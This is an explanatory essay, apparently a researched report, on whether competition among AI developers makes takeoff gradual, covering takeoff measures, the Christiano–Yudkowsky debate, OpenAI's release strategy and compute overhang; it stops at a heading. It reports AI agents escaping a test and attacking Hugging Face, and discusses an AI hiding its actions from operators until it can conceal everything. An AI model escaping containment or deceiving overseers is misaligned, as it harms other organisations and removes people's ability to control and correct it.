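# Whether competition between AI developers makes takeoff gradual, and what policy could slow it

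## What a soft takeoff is and how it is measured

In artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the transition from systems that roughly match people at important work to systems that far exceed them. The takeoff is soft, or gradual, if it lasts years and goes through intermediate systems that people see and use. It is fast if it lasts months or less. During a soft takeoff, researchers could study weaker versions of the final systems and governments would have time to pass laws, but a takeoff of a few weeks would leave almost no time for either.

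In the book *Superintelligence*, according to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. People now call a takeoff of a few years slow, but it would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

A few firms build the most capable AI systems and compete to sell access to them. Some people expect this competition to produce a soft takeoff, because each firm has a reason to release every improvement as soon as it can. Others expect the firms to race for a very large prize, which would shorten the takeoff or let one firm get far ahead of the rest.

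### Four separate questions

People often confuse four questions about takeoff: when it starts, how long it lasts, whether it includes jumps, and how many developers remain about equally advanced during it. Answering one mostly doesn't answer the others.

Forecasters discuss the starting date under the name "timelines". METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from a non-profit that tests AI systems, covers only that date. It leaves out takeoff, which METR takes to be the time from AI that outdoes human AI researchers to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. An early start can go with a long takeoff, and *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the case that this pairing might be the safest one available. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can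 do nearly any mental work as well as a person.)

Much of the public disagreement is also about when advanced AI will arrive. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sees a chance of more than 50 percent. Neither figure alone determines how long takeoff would last.

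A jump, or discontinuity, is an advance far larger than the earlier trend would suggest. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes large jumps as rare in the history of technology and reviews reasons why AI might be an exception. One is that humans are vastly more successful than other hominids despite the small evolutionary distance between them.

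The number of developers is the easiest of the four to confuse with speed. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a continuous, more widely spread acceleration was more likely than a breakthrough within a small group. That comparison ties speed to the number of participants. But five companies could go through a six-month takeoff at the same time, and a single company without rivals could take ten years.

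### Measuring takeoff by world output

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the best-known numerical test, which counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. World output now grows at roughly 3 percent a year and takes more than two decades to double, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an economic upheaval.

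The test measures AI only indirectly, through the economy. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a short online post, suggests that AI could improve steadily for years while it is too small a part of the economy to show up in the growth figures, and then suddenly dominate them. One reader's reply offers a simple case for checking this. In it, AI can do whatever people do, so world output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year. The table compares this case with one in which AI output grows tenfold every year.

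| Year | AI output (tripling) | World output | AI output (tenfold) | World output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 1 | 101 |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 10 | 110 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

If AI output triples every year, world output almost exactly doubles in the first four years and then doubles again in the fifth. With a little ordinary growth in human output, this case just passes as slow. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling of world output begins shortly after year 3, when output is only about 12 percent above where it started, so this case fails the test badly. Yet in both cases AI output grows by a constant factor every year, without a jump.

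The blog Astral Codex Ten compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. It also explains why the term "slow takeoff" is misleading. If a gradual takeoff and a sudden one reach the same level on the same date, the gradual one is ahead until then, because the intermediate systems already exist. So someone who expects a gradual takeoff expects more change in the near term.

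In a November 2026 interview, Christiano gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, singles out his remark that there is "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth. World output is not growing nearly fast enough to double in four years. If superintelligence did arrive within a year, the takeoff would probably count as fast by the 2018 test, unless the economy then took many years to respond.

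### Measuring takeoff by what AI can do

Other measures track capability directly. In January 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, released a report with a simulation in which both rising investment and AI's own contribution speed up AI research. Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20 percent of the work in the economy, weighted by its value, and AI that could do all of it. Because this measure is based on what AI could do, it excludes the time firms take to put the AI to use.

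The answer depends heavily on how much harder the end point is to reach than the starting point. Davidson measured that gap in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and estimated it at anywhere from a factor of ten to a factor of a billion, with the most weight around 10,000. The central result, as Astral Codex Ten summarises it, was about three years from the starting point to the end point, with superintelligence 1 to 12 months after that. The simulation put AGI around 2040, but AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and that newer data move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

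The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from the point when an AI company has an Automated Coder. In the August 2026 version of its forecast, the group defines this as AI so good that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo equates that with coding about 20 times faster than people manage unaided, and guessed that the speedup in August was about 2 times. The next milestones are the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary, and then Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Takeoff ends with this last system or, in some of the group's figures, with superintelligence.

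In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30 percent chance that the transition from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60 percent chance that it would take less than three. He had raised the model's own estimates of 26 and 43 percent, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought the dates forward in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because METR had measured a sharp acceleration at one company. They now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and give a 35 to 65 percent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so they apply poorly to a world with strong regulation.

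These measures can give different results for the same events. If an AI company automated its own coding while AI could do only a small part of the work elsewhere, Davidson's takeoff would not have begun. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the policy institute RAND, helps keep the measures apart by treating capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate stages. It cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median for full automation of labour was 2116. The 69-year gap comes from the definition, although some of it surely reflects how people respond to different wording.

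*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists more end points, including the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. That point could arrive long before growth statistics change, which is a good reason not to rely on world output alone.

### How AI speeds up its own development

All the fast scenarios above depend on a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system does part of the work of building its successor, so the successor arrives sooner. The successor is more capable and does a larger part of the work, so the system after that arrives sooner still. The loop has no single starting moment, as Mowshowitz points out, and its early effects are small. If AI does 1 percent of the research instantly, people still do the other 99 percent, and the project finishes 1 percent sooner. At 50 percent the project takes half the time, at 90 percent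 a tenth, and at 99 percent a hundredth.

The number of AI copies alone could make the last stage very quick. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a worked example of Davidson's. Suppose 20,000 researchers now double the quality of AI software every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AGI arrives, the easy discoveries are gone, so suppose the next doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one, so a developer able to train AGI could use a tenth of that power to run about 100 million copies. Dividing the work among them gives a doubling in about two weeks, though Davidson's answer is about a month.

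The copies may spend much of that time waiting, however, because large training runs take months and new chips need factories. Davidson represents this bottleneck with a standard formula from economics. In a version with two equally weighted inputs, research labour L and compute K, research output is (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ sets how well one input can replace the other. Davidson used ρ = −0.5, based on comparable cases in the economy. With K fixed at 1, a hundred times more labour raises research output only about 3.3 times, and no amount of labour can raise it more than fourfold. Davidson's full simulation has many more parts and still usually produces an explosion, but a strong enough bottleneck can prevent it.

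Takeoff speed also depends on whether the loop strengthens or fades. In the AI Futures Project's model, new ideas get harder to find, but AI also gets better at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. If the gains in taste outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 70 percent as long as the last, ten doublings take a little over three years. If each takes 30 percent longer instead, they take more than 42 years. The project's simulations therefore range from a takeoff that lasts months to one that stalls until more compute arrives. In August 2026, the project added a delay to its simulations because a better algorithm has no effect on a model until someone trains a model with it. This made the simulated takeoffs somewhat slower.

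According to Sarma and colleagues, the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains is how much AI is speeding up AI research. Developers can best observe this speedup in their own work, and competition gives them a reason not to share what they observe.

### What "competitive market" can mean

At the end of 2026, the frontier developers, meaning the companies whose best models are among the most capable in existence, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's strongest public model is Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's is GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google recently released Neon. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that Astra equals Fable on one broad capability index and trails it by three points on another.

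Whether that makes a competitive market depends on what the phrase means. It can simply mean that several developers exist, which is clearly true. Economists often mean free entry, where high profits draw in new firms that compete those profits away. Several developers can exist without free entry if a newcomer cannot get enough compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on) or enough skilled researchers.

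The phrase can also mean that leads are small, so rivals would soon overtake any company that stopped improving. The number of companies doesn't show how large the leads are, since one of ten developers could be two years ahead of the rest. The scores for Fable and Astra are better evidence, though they cover only publicly available models.

In the remaining sense, which concerns reward, a contest is winner-take-all if most of the reward goes to whoever arrives first. In an ordinary market, by contrast, a slightly better product earns slightly more, and the second-best seller still makes a living. The extreme case of winner-take-all is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. A contest can be winner-take-all even between close rivals, as when two inventors are level the day before one of them gets the patent.

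## The argument that competition makes progress gradual

Most people who expect competition to make takeoff gradual think that companies looking for profit will find and use each improvement while it is still small, so nobody gets the chance to discover a huge one later. Their argument doesn't rely on the companies being careful. The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of it in 2008, and Christiano's 2018 essay contains the best-known version. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered both of them at length, so the points of disagreement are fairly clear.

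### Hanson's imaginary tool company

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in blog posts that later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely quickly.) Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help improve other tools. It sells almost nothing and uses each better tool to build the next one, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools help improve other tools all the time, but Hanson thought that bursts of such improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, at most three in human history were strong enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

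The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse seen in public. The team was years ahead in a technology that later spread everywhere, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation in the post *Friendly Teams* (2008) is that an effective tool needs "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have travelled through time to see modern tools.

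One team's failure is weak evidence, and Engelbart's computers couldn't invent anything themselves. Yudkowsky's reply focused on how quickly a competitor can use what it produces in its own further work. He thought this speed, and the way earlier wins make later ones easier, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson answered that he didn't see why AIs would have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

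Hanson also wrote that the best company in an industry tends to have a larger lead if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and a smaller one if companies share standards, buy from each other or can easily learn what their rivals are doing. In Hanson's view, farming and industry produced less one-sided results than the origin of life mainly because information leaked more easily by then. An AI company's ideas can leak when its staff move to a rival, its researchers publish, or competitors study and imitate its products.

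The number of competitors matters too. Hanson noted that as competitors are added, the best one's lead over the second best shrinks, but its lead over the average grows. Suppose the quality of each company's product follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. If there are two companies, the better one leads by about 11 points on average. If there are ten, the best leads the second best by only about 5 points, although it is about 15 points above the average. This result depends on the bell curve. If quality comes mostly from rare, enormous successes, adding companies may not shrink the lead and can even increase it.

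### Christiano's version

Christiano made a similar argument about AI. Before anyone builds an extremely intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because it is easier. The slightly worse one would still be extremely useful, so people would pay for it. The profits would attract more investment in research until the easy improvements ran out. By the time the extremely intelligent AI arrived, earlier systems would have already changed the world a lot, and the last step would be small.

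In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's 2018 essay point by point and then debated it with him (transcript in Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). In one passage they discussed, Christiano wrote that if a company can raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising $X/2 for an AI that could "merely radically transform the world". Whoever did so would earn six months of "absurd profits".

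Suppose the final system costs $8 billion to train, and a $4 billion version from six months earlier would earn $20 billion a year. The earlier version would earn $10 billion before the better system replaced it. A $2 billion version from six months before that, earning $10 billion a year, would bring in $5 billion. As long as halving the training cost only halves the earnings, about every version earns back two and a half times its cost, so some company will build it. But if the $4 billion version would earn only $200 million a year, it would bring in $100 million before its replacement arrived. No company seeking a profit would build it, and the $8 billion system would seem sudden. Whether competition makes progress gradual therefore depends largely on how quickly an AI loses value as it gets worse, and Christiano thinks it loses value slowly.

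Christiano reasons similarly about AI that does AI research. If AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, then when it first matches the human contribution, progress would be about twice as fast as before, rather than thousands of times as fast. In 2021 he guessed that AI would need about a year at that point to double its impact. If AI could double its abilities in ten seconds when it overtook human researchers, he asked, why hadn't it overtaken them earlier, when it was slower? His point was that the extremely fast scenarios skip a period in which AI is only slightly better than people at research.

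Christiano isn't certain of any of this. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Would a slightly worse AI matter?

Yudkowsky mostly accepts that a slightly worse system will come first, but denies that it has to be nearly as valuable. He asked which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 percent of Amazon's market value. He also pointed out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and 10 percent of its transactions. Some abilities are useful only when they are complete. An AI that can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to do nothing suspicious, since they would catch it, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything.

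Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces, on average, less than one neutron in the next generation, the reaction dies out, and if it produces more than one, the reaction grows. He stressed how differently averages of 0.999 and 1.001 behave. Starting from a million neutrons, 10,000 generations leave about 45 neutrons at 0.999 and about 22 billion at 1.001, so a tiny difference in the design decides whether the reaction dies out or grows.

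The comparison is less convincing given how long a generation of AI might take. At 1.001, the number of neutrons takes nearly 700 generations to double. That is still very quick in a reactor, where a generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. But if each generation of AI needs a training run of several months, an AI that barely crossed the threshold would hardly improve for years. So the comparison supports a fast takeoff only if AI's improvement cycles are very short or each one brings a large gain. Yudkowsky does expect something like this. He thinks AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month, or possibly an hour.

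His other objection is that a useful AI may not be able to earn much. Designing a vaccine already takes about a day, he argued, and the remaining years go to getting permission to sell it. Houses and aircraft face similar obstacles. He concluded that moderately clever AI would earn little and attract little investment, while an AI clever enough to get around every obstacle would change everything at once. Christiano answered that AI could still help to make other things, including factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors. He thought that some governments would refuse to allow this, but probably not all of them.

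Yudkowsky is right that regulation could keep a fairly powerful AI from having much effect on economic growth statistics. His objection is weaker for software, which he described as relatively unregulated. AI companies can sell coding tools without waiting years for approval, and coding is also one of the most useful skills for AI research. The companies therefore have a commercial reason to improve one of the abilities that matter most for takeoff, even if regulation keeps AI out of industries such as home building.

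### Could everyone miss the decisive idea?

The investor Peter Thiel uses "secrets" to mean things that people could find out but few have. Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's view leaves no room for a secret about how to build advanced AI. If there were no secrets, nobody could spend $1 billion on computing power for the right approach before someone else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thinks the world is much less efficient than that. If governments and investors were that alert, he said, mRNA vaccine factories would have been ready when Covid-19 appeared.

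Yudkowsky also gave examples from technology. Many people were spending money on ways to travel when the Wright brothers built their aircraft, and companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. But in both cases, hardly anyone else was trying the same approach. He claims that large advances often come from areas where too few people are investing for their efforts to overlap.

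Christiano replied that spending on the particular problem is what matters, and that things are easier to improve when little has been spent on them. Go programs improved quickly when a large lab took over from individual programmers, he said, but even that jump equaled only a few years of earlier progress. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky the following week, he added that general investment in "Better Software" is no reason to expect slow progress at Go. He made a similar point about flight in a conversation with Ngo and colleagues, saying that the Wright brothers' aircraft had to get much better before it was important. He thought this was closely connected to why so few people were working on it.

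Christiano's argument depends on AI becoming a crowded field before it becomes decisive. In 2021 he estimated that the world spent roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he expected this to reach trillions. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending to date were $100 billion and the world then spent $1 trillion in a single year. With a jump like that, developers wouldn't have had time to use up the easy improvements at each level of spending.

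Rob Bensinger, who took part in a further discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, also pointed out that an algorithm might exist that could do science as well as people without needing much computing power. He is right that the number of companies doesn't change whether such an algorithm exists, but it does affect how soon somebody finds it. An algorithm that developers find early, while their computers and other methods are still weak, would probably cause a smaller jump than the same algorithm found later.

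The argument depends heavily on what developers believe, as an invented example shows. Suppose a new training method would be worth $1 billion a year to a developer that had it to itself, and testing it would cost $50 million. Each developer that can afford the test has some independent chance every month of thinking of the method and trying it.

| Developers able to pay | Monthly chance for each | Average wait until one tries it | Chance that nobody has after a year |
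|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 months | 54% |
| 5 | 5% | 4.4 months | 5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 17 years | 94% |

With five developers and a 5 percent chance each per month, the method probably won't stay unused for long. Whoever finds it has it alone until a second developer finds it too. If the other four still have a 5 percent chance each, the second developer takes a little over five months on average, and the first earns about $450 million in that time. If leaks raise their chance to 20 percent a month, the second takes less than two months on average, and the first earns about $140 million. That is still more than the $50 million cost of the test, but if the test cost $200 million, a developer might prefer to wait and copy someone else. So the free spread of ideas keeps leads small, but it can also reduce the investment that the argument relies on.

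The last row is the case that worries Yudkowsky. The five developers have plenty of money, but nearly all their researchers think the method is a waste of time. They may well think so because they have read the same papers, in which case five developers are barely more likely than one to try it. The method could also become more valuable as the developers' computing power grows. Competition is therefore much better at removing gains that companies can see than gains that they all dismiss.

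A company may keep a large advantage for a long time even when everyone can see it. When Yudkowsky asked how the chip designer Nvidia could charge about ten times what its chips cost, Christiano answered that little money had been at stake until then, and predicted that rivals would reduce the markup. He admitted that he had lost a similar bet over the previous year, when his other semiconductor shares rose 50 percent and Nvidia rose 70 percent. Nvidia later became the most valuable company in the world. Chips are harder to copy than algorithms, so I wouldn't apply this example directly to AI models, but it is a problem for the view that investors close large gaps quickly.

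### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a threshold in intelligence comes from evolution. Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains and a very similar design, yet only humans build nuclear plants. The Astral Codex Ten post adds that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees also roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, without a comparable effect. Humans and chimpanzees are about 7 million years apart, out of 500 million years of animal evolution. The post equates this to about one year of AI's history since 1955, but calls the comparison forced.

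Christiano answers that evolution wasn't optimizing for the abilities in question, since chimpanzees didn't survive by doing science or building up technology. A few simple changes could have made them much better at both and still gone unused for millions of years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit would have done this years earlier.

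Because AI developers care about usefulness, Christiano argued, they will build a more general kind of intelligence as early as they can if it helps, even if the first version is slow or expensive. The first general systems would then be much weaker than people.

Yudkowsky called this last point very plausible but didn't think it settled much. Evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to a human by adding fairly few genes, so small changes with very wide effects must be possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. A weak general system also might not stay weak, because its developer could get excited and give it 100 times as much computing power.

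The chimpanzee comparison shows that large steps in ability are possible, but it gives little evidence about how soon companies would find them. The Astral Codex Ten post concludes that the comparison shouldn't carry too much weight, which seems right. The possibility of a hundredfold increase in computing power is a better objection. But a developer can make that increase only if it was using a hundredth of what it could afford, so the disagreement depends on how much developers are already spending. Language models have become more general in stages since 2021, with several companies selling each stage, and this looks more like what Christiano described. Yudkowsky considered the models of 2021 shallow and thought that a deeper kind of generality could still appear suddenly, which a few years of steady progress can't rule out.

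### A gradual takeoff can still be short

If Christiano is right, a developer is unlikely to find an enormous improvement that everyone else has missed, and weaker versions of the most powerful systems will already be in use. This depends on companies using each improvement when they find it. Christiano said in 2021 that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing. The unused improvements would pile up in the meantime.

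The argument doesn't imply that takeoff must last many years. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that a gradual takeoff could finish sooner than a sudden one, because developers apply AI to AI research throughout instead of only near the end.

In Christiano's illustration, the speed of AI research doubles after 12 months, then after another 6, then after another 3. If this pattern continued, ten doublings would make research about 1,000 times faster in just under two years. The first five would take 23 months and the last five about three weeks. Each doubling follows from the one before, without any secret or sudden discovery. For the first year, a company three weeks behind the leader would do research at nearly the same speed. But when the leader finished its tenth doubling, that company would have finished only its fifth, and its research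 would be 32 times slower.

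## The argument for releasing AI early and in small steps

OpenAI's leaders have argued that developers should start early and release their AI often, in small steps, because they think this will make takeoff smoother. This recommendation is separate from Christiano's prediction about what competing companies will do.

### OpenAI's strategy from 2023 to 2026

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out a plan for the company to release a series of increasingly powerful systems and gain experience with each one. He argued that this would let people see what AI could do, give governments time to regulate it, and avoid a situation where there was only one chance to get everything right.

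Altman sorted possible futures by whether AGI arrives soon or late and whether takeoff is fast or slow. He wrote that many people at OpenAI considered "soon and slow" the safest combination. He thought an early start would make it easier for developers to coordinate and would leave less spare computing power for a sudden advance. The coordination argument makes some sense, because only a few companies led the field in 2023 and waiting might have brought in more.

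Altman wrote that OpenAI would change its release plans if releases began to do more harm than good, for example by "accelerating an unsafe race". He also expected the last part of takeoff to be fast even if it began slowly, and thought developers might have to slow down together at critical moments.

In OpenAI's *Ten years* (December 2025), Altman still called the strategy "one of our best decisions ever" and said it had become the industry standard. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that the strategy also suits a company that makes money by selling AI.

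OpenAI's leaders changed how they talked about pace during 2026. In spring its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised large improvements, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. Altman told Axios (2026) in early September that progress on alignment, meaning getting AI to do what people intend, would probably set OpenAI's pace from then on. A few days later, in the same week that OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

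### What frequent releases can do

Suppose a company's AI becomes twice as useful every year. If the company releases a new version once a year, its customers get the whole doubling in one day, whereas monthly releases give them steps of about 6 percent. Frequent releases make the changes the public sees more gradual, but the company's own AI improves just as fast.

Releases can also reveal faults while they are still small, because millions of users try things that a company's testers never thought of. This helps only if the faults of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. If an AI is too weak to gain anything by deceiving people, researchers may learn little from it about one that could gain a lot.

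Developers can do some of this learning without releasing anything. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that safety researchers could study unreleased models if developers gave them access, whereas society mostly needs widespread use to adapt. In summer 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The world learned about a serious fault from a test, though it would have been better to find it without an attack on another company.

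Releasing an improvement doesn't guarantee that people notice it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, found that hardly anyone was using OpenAI's "thinking" models nearly a year after their release. When GPT-5 began switching users to them automatically, many users got about a year's worth of improvements at once, even though OpenAI had released them in steps.

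### The compute overhang

A compute overhang is unused computing power that allows a sudden advance once someone uses it. Some argue that slowing AI development creates one. An AI's abilities depend partly on how much compute its developer trains it with, and the supply of compute grows every year as chips improve and factories make more of them. As long as developers train with about as much compute as they can afford, their largest training runs grow only as fast as the supply. If a rule stops them from training larger models but doesn't stop the chipmakers, the gap between the compute they could use and the compute they do use keeps growing. When the rule ends, they can use all the available compute in their next training run.

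In the invented example below, the compute a developer can afford doubles every year, and a pause keeps the largest training run at its original size through year 3.

| Year | Largest run without a pause | With a pause, then full catch-up | With a pause, then the old growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 4 |

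If developers catch up fully, the largest run grows sixteenfold in the year after the pause. They end up where they would have been anyway, but nobody has experience with the systems in between. If growth only resumes at its old rate, developers stay three years behind and there is no jump.

A reader of the online post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* guessed that after a three-year pause the same money would buy 64 times as much compute, assuming three new generations of Nvidia chips, each four times as good as the last. Nvidia's generations have come roughly two years apart, so even if each were four times as good, three years would give about eight times as much compute.

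The argument depends on chip production continuing during the pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* doubts that it would continue at the same rate, because AI companies are major buyers of the chips. But if the pause let companies keep selling their existing models, they would still need chips to run them. *We're not ready*, another online post, warns that lifting a temporary ban on large training runs might lead to "extraordinarily fast progress" if the ban didn't also cover hardware and better algorithms.

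Developers must also be able to make good use of the extra chips. AI Impacts asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. It would probably have been a lot weaker, since developers learned from every model they trained in between. Suppose half of all progress comes from chips and half from research, and a one-year pause stops only the research. Afterwards, developers would make a jump worth half a year of progress but still be half a year behind where they would have been. The pause would be less useful than it looked, but it would still delay the most powerful systems. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that people often don't say whether they think an overhang makes a pause harmful or only less helpful.

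Finally, the spare chips matter only if the limit ends suddenly or somebody gets around it. Temporary bans often leave permanent rules behind. American scientists stopped experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the ban with strict guidelines a year later. AI Impacts notes that regulation is still stricter than it was before the ban. But a court could strike down a limit on AI overnight, and a government might drop one if a foreign rival got ahead.

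The historical evidence for overhangs is thin. AI Impacts looked at several hundred graphs of technological progress and found only one case that came close, the land speed record. Progress on the record stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose extremely quickly for two years without quite returning to its earlier trend. AI Impacts doesn't count how many technologies a ban or war had held back, so its search can't show what share of them caught up afterwards. Finding only one close case is still a good reason to treat a large overhang as a risk of some pauses rather than the normal result.

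### Slow adoption as a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor think people worry too much about how fast AI improves. In their view, AI has benefits and risks only when somebody deploys it, and deployment takes time because people have to build products, change their habits and reorganise their workplaces. Factories, for instance, had to change how they worked before they could benefit much from electricity.

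In slides for a talk, Narayanan reports that 40 percent of American adults use generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. He estimates that this raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of the range imply that AI saves about a quarter of each hour in which people use it. At that rate, using AI in a third of all work hours would raise productivity by only about 8 percent, though better AI would save more time per hour.

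Narayanan also thinks slow adoption limits AI development itself. He argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which took decades for self-driving cars. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* takes this to mean that each round of progress must wait until the previous one is in wide use. If so, takeoff would be gradual whatever OpenAI did. But early releases would also speed up AI development by giving AI more chances to learn.

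According to the same analysis, an AI that became extremely good at coding might get around this limit by picking up general skills that let it advance elsewhere without much feedback from the world. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the ideas of slow adoption and strict speed limits on progress. AI companies don't seem to adopt AI slowly. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement can't remove bottlenecks that lie outside the AI. That may be true of experiments in the physical world, but it is less clear for coding, which an AI can practise on a computer.

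The history of tractors also fits their view less well than it first appears. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate that farmers in the Wheat Belt adopted tractors in the 1920s, but tractors took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt. Rinehart quotes the economist Daniel Gross, who explains that early tractors suited only a narrow range of jobs. In that case, farmers were partly waiting for a better tractor. Language models can already do many kinds of work, so this cause of delay may be weaker for them.

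The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against the claim that risks come only from deployment, because the agents behind it were still in a test. Slow adoption gives workers and employers more time to adjust, but it doesn't help much against an AI that gets out of its developer's control.

### How early release feeds the race

Some critics think OpenAI's strategy made takeoff faster. In a comment on Altman's 2023 text, one reader wrote that ChatGPT "did massively accelerate race dynamics" and suspected that OpenAI's real motive was profit. The reader accepted that an early start might make coordination easier, but only if companies used the opportunity.

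When a product succeeds, rivals learn that its approach works and investors learn that it is profitable. AI Impacts lists several ways that AI progress leads to more progress, including higher revenue, more investment and more researchers who want to join. If OpenAI had waited, another company might have released something like ChatGPT a few months later, so nobody can say how much of the race OpenAI caused. But the objection still weakens both parts of Altman's case, because early release attracts more developers, which makes coordination harder, and brings in money for chips that nobody would otherwise have built.

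Those chips are in use, so they aren't an overhang in the usual sense, but they could still allow a sudden advance. A company that uses three quarters of its chips to serve customers could quadruple its research compute by turning the customers away. It would lose a lot of revenue, so it would probably do this only if it expected a much larger reward from getting ahead.

Frequent releases can also give the public a false idea of how far AI has come if a company uses a better model internally for months. This matters more now that Altman expects safety to limit OpenAI's pace, which Axios took to mean that companies will have to slow their releases. If they slow only the releases and keep training at full speed, the public will see less of what the most advanced models can do, and the eventual release will be a larger step.

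### When extra time is most useful

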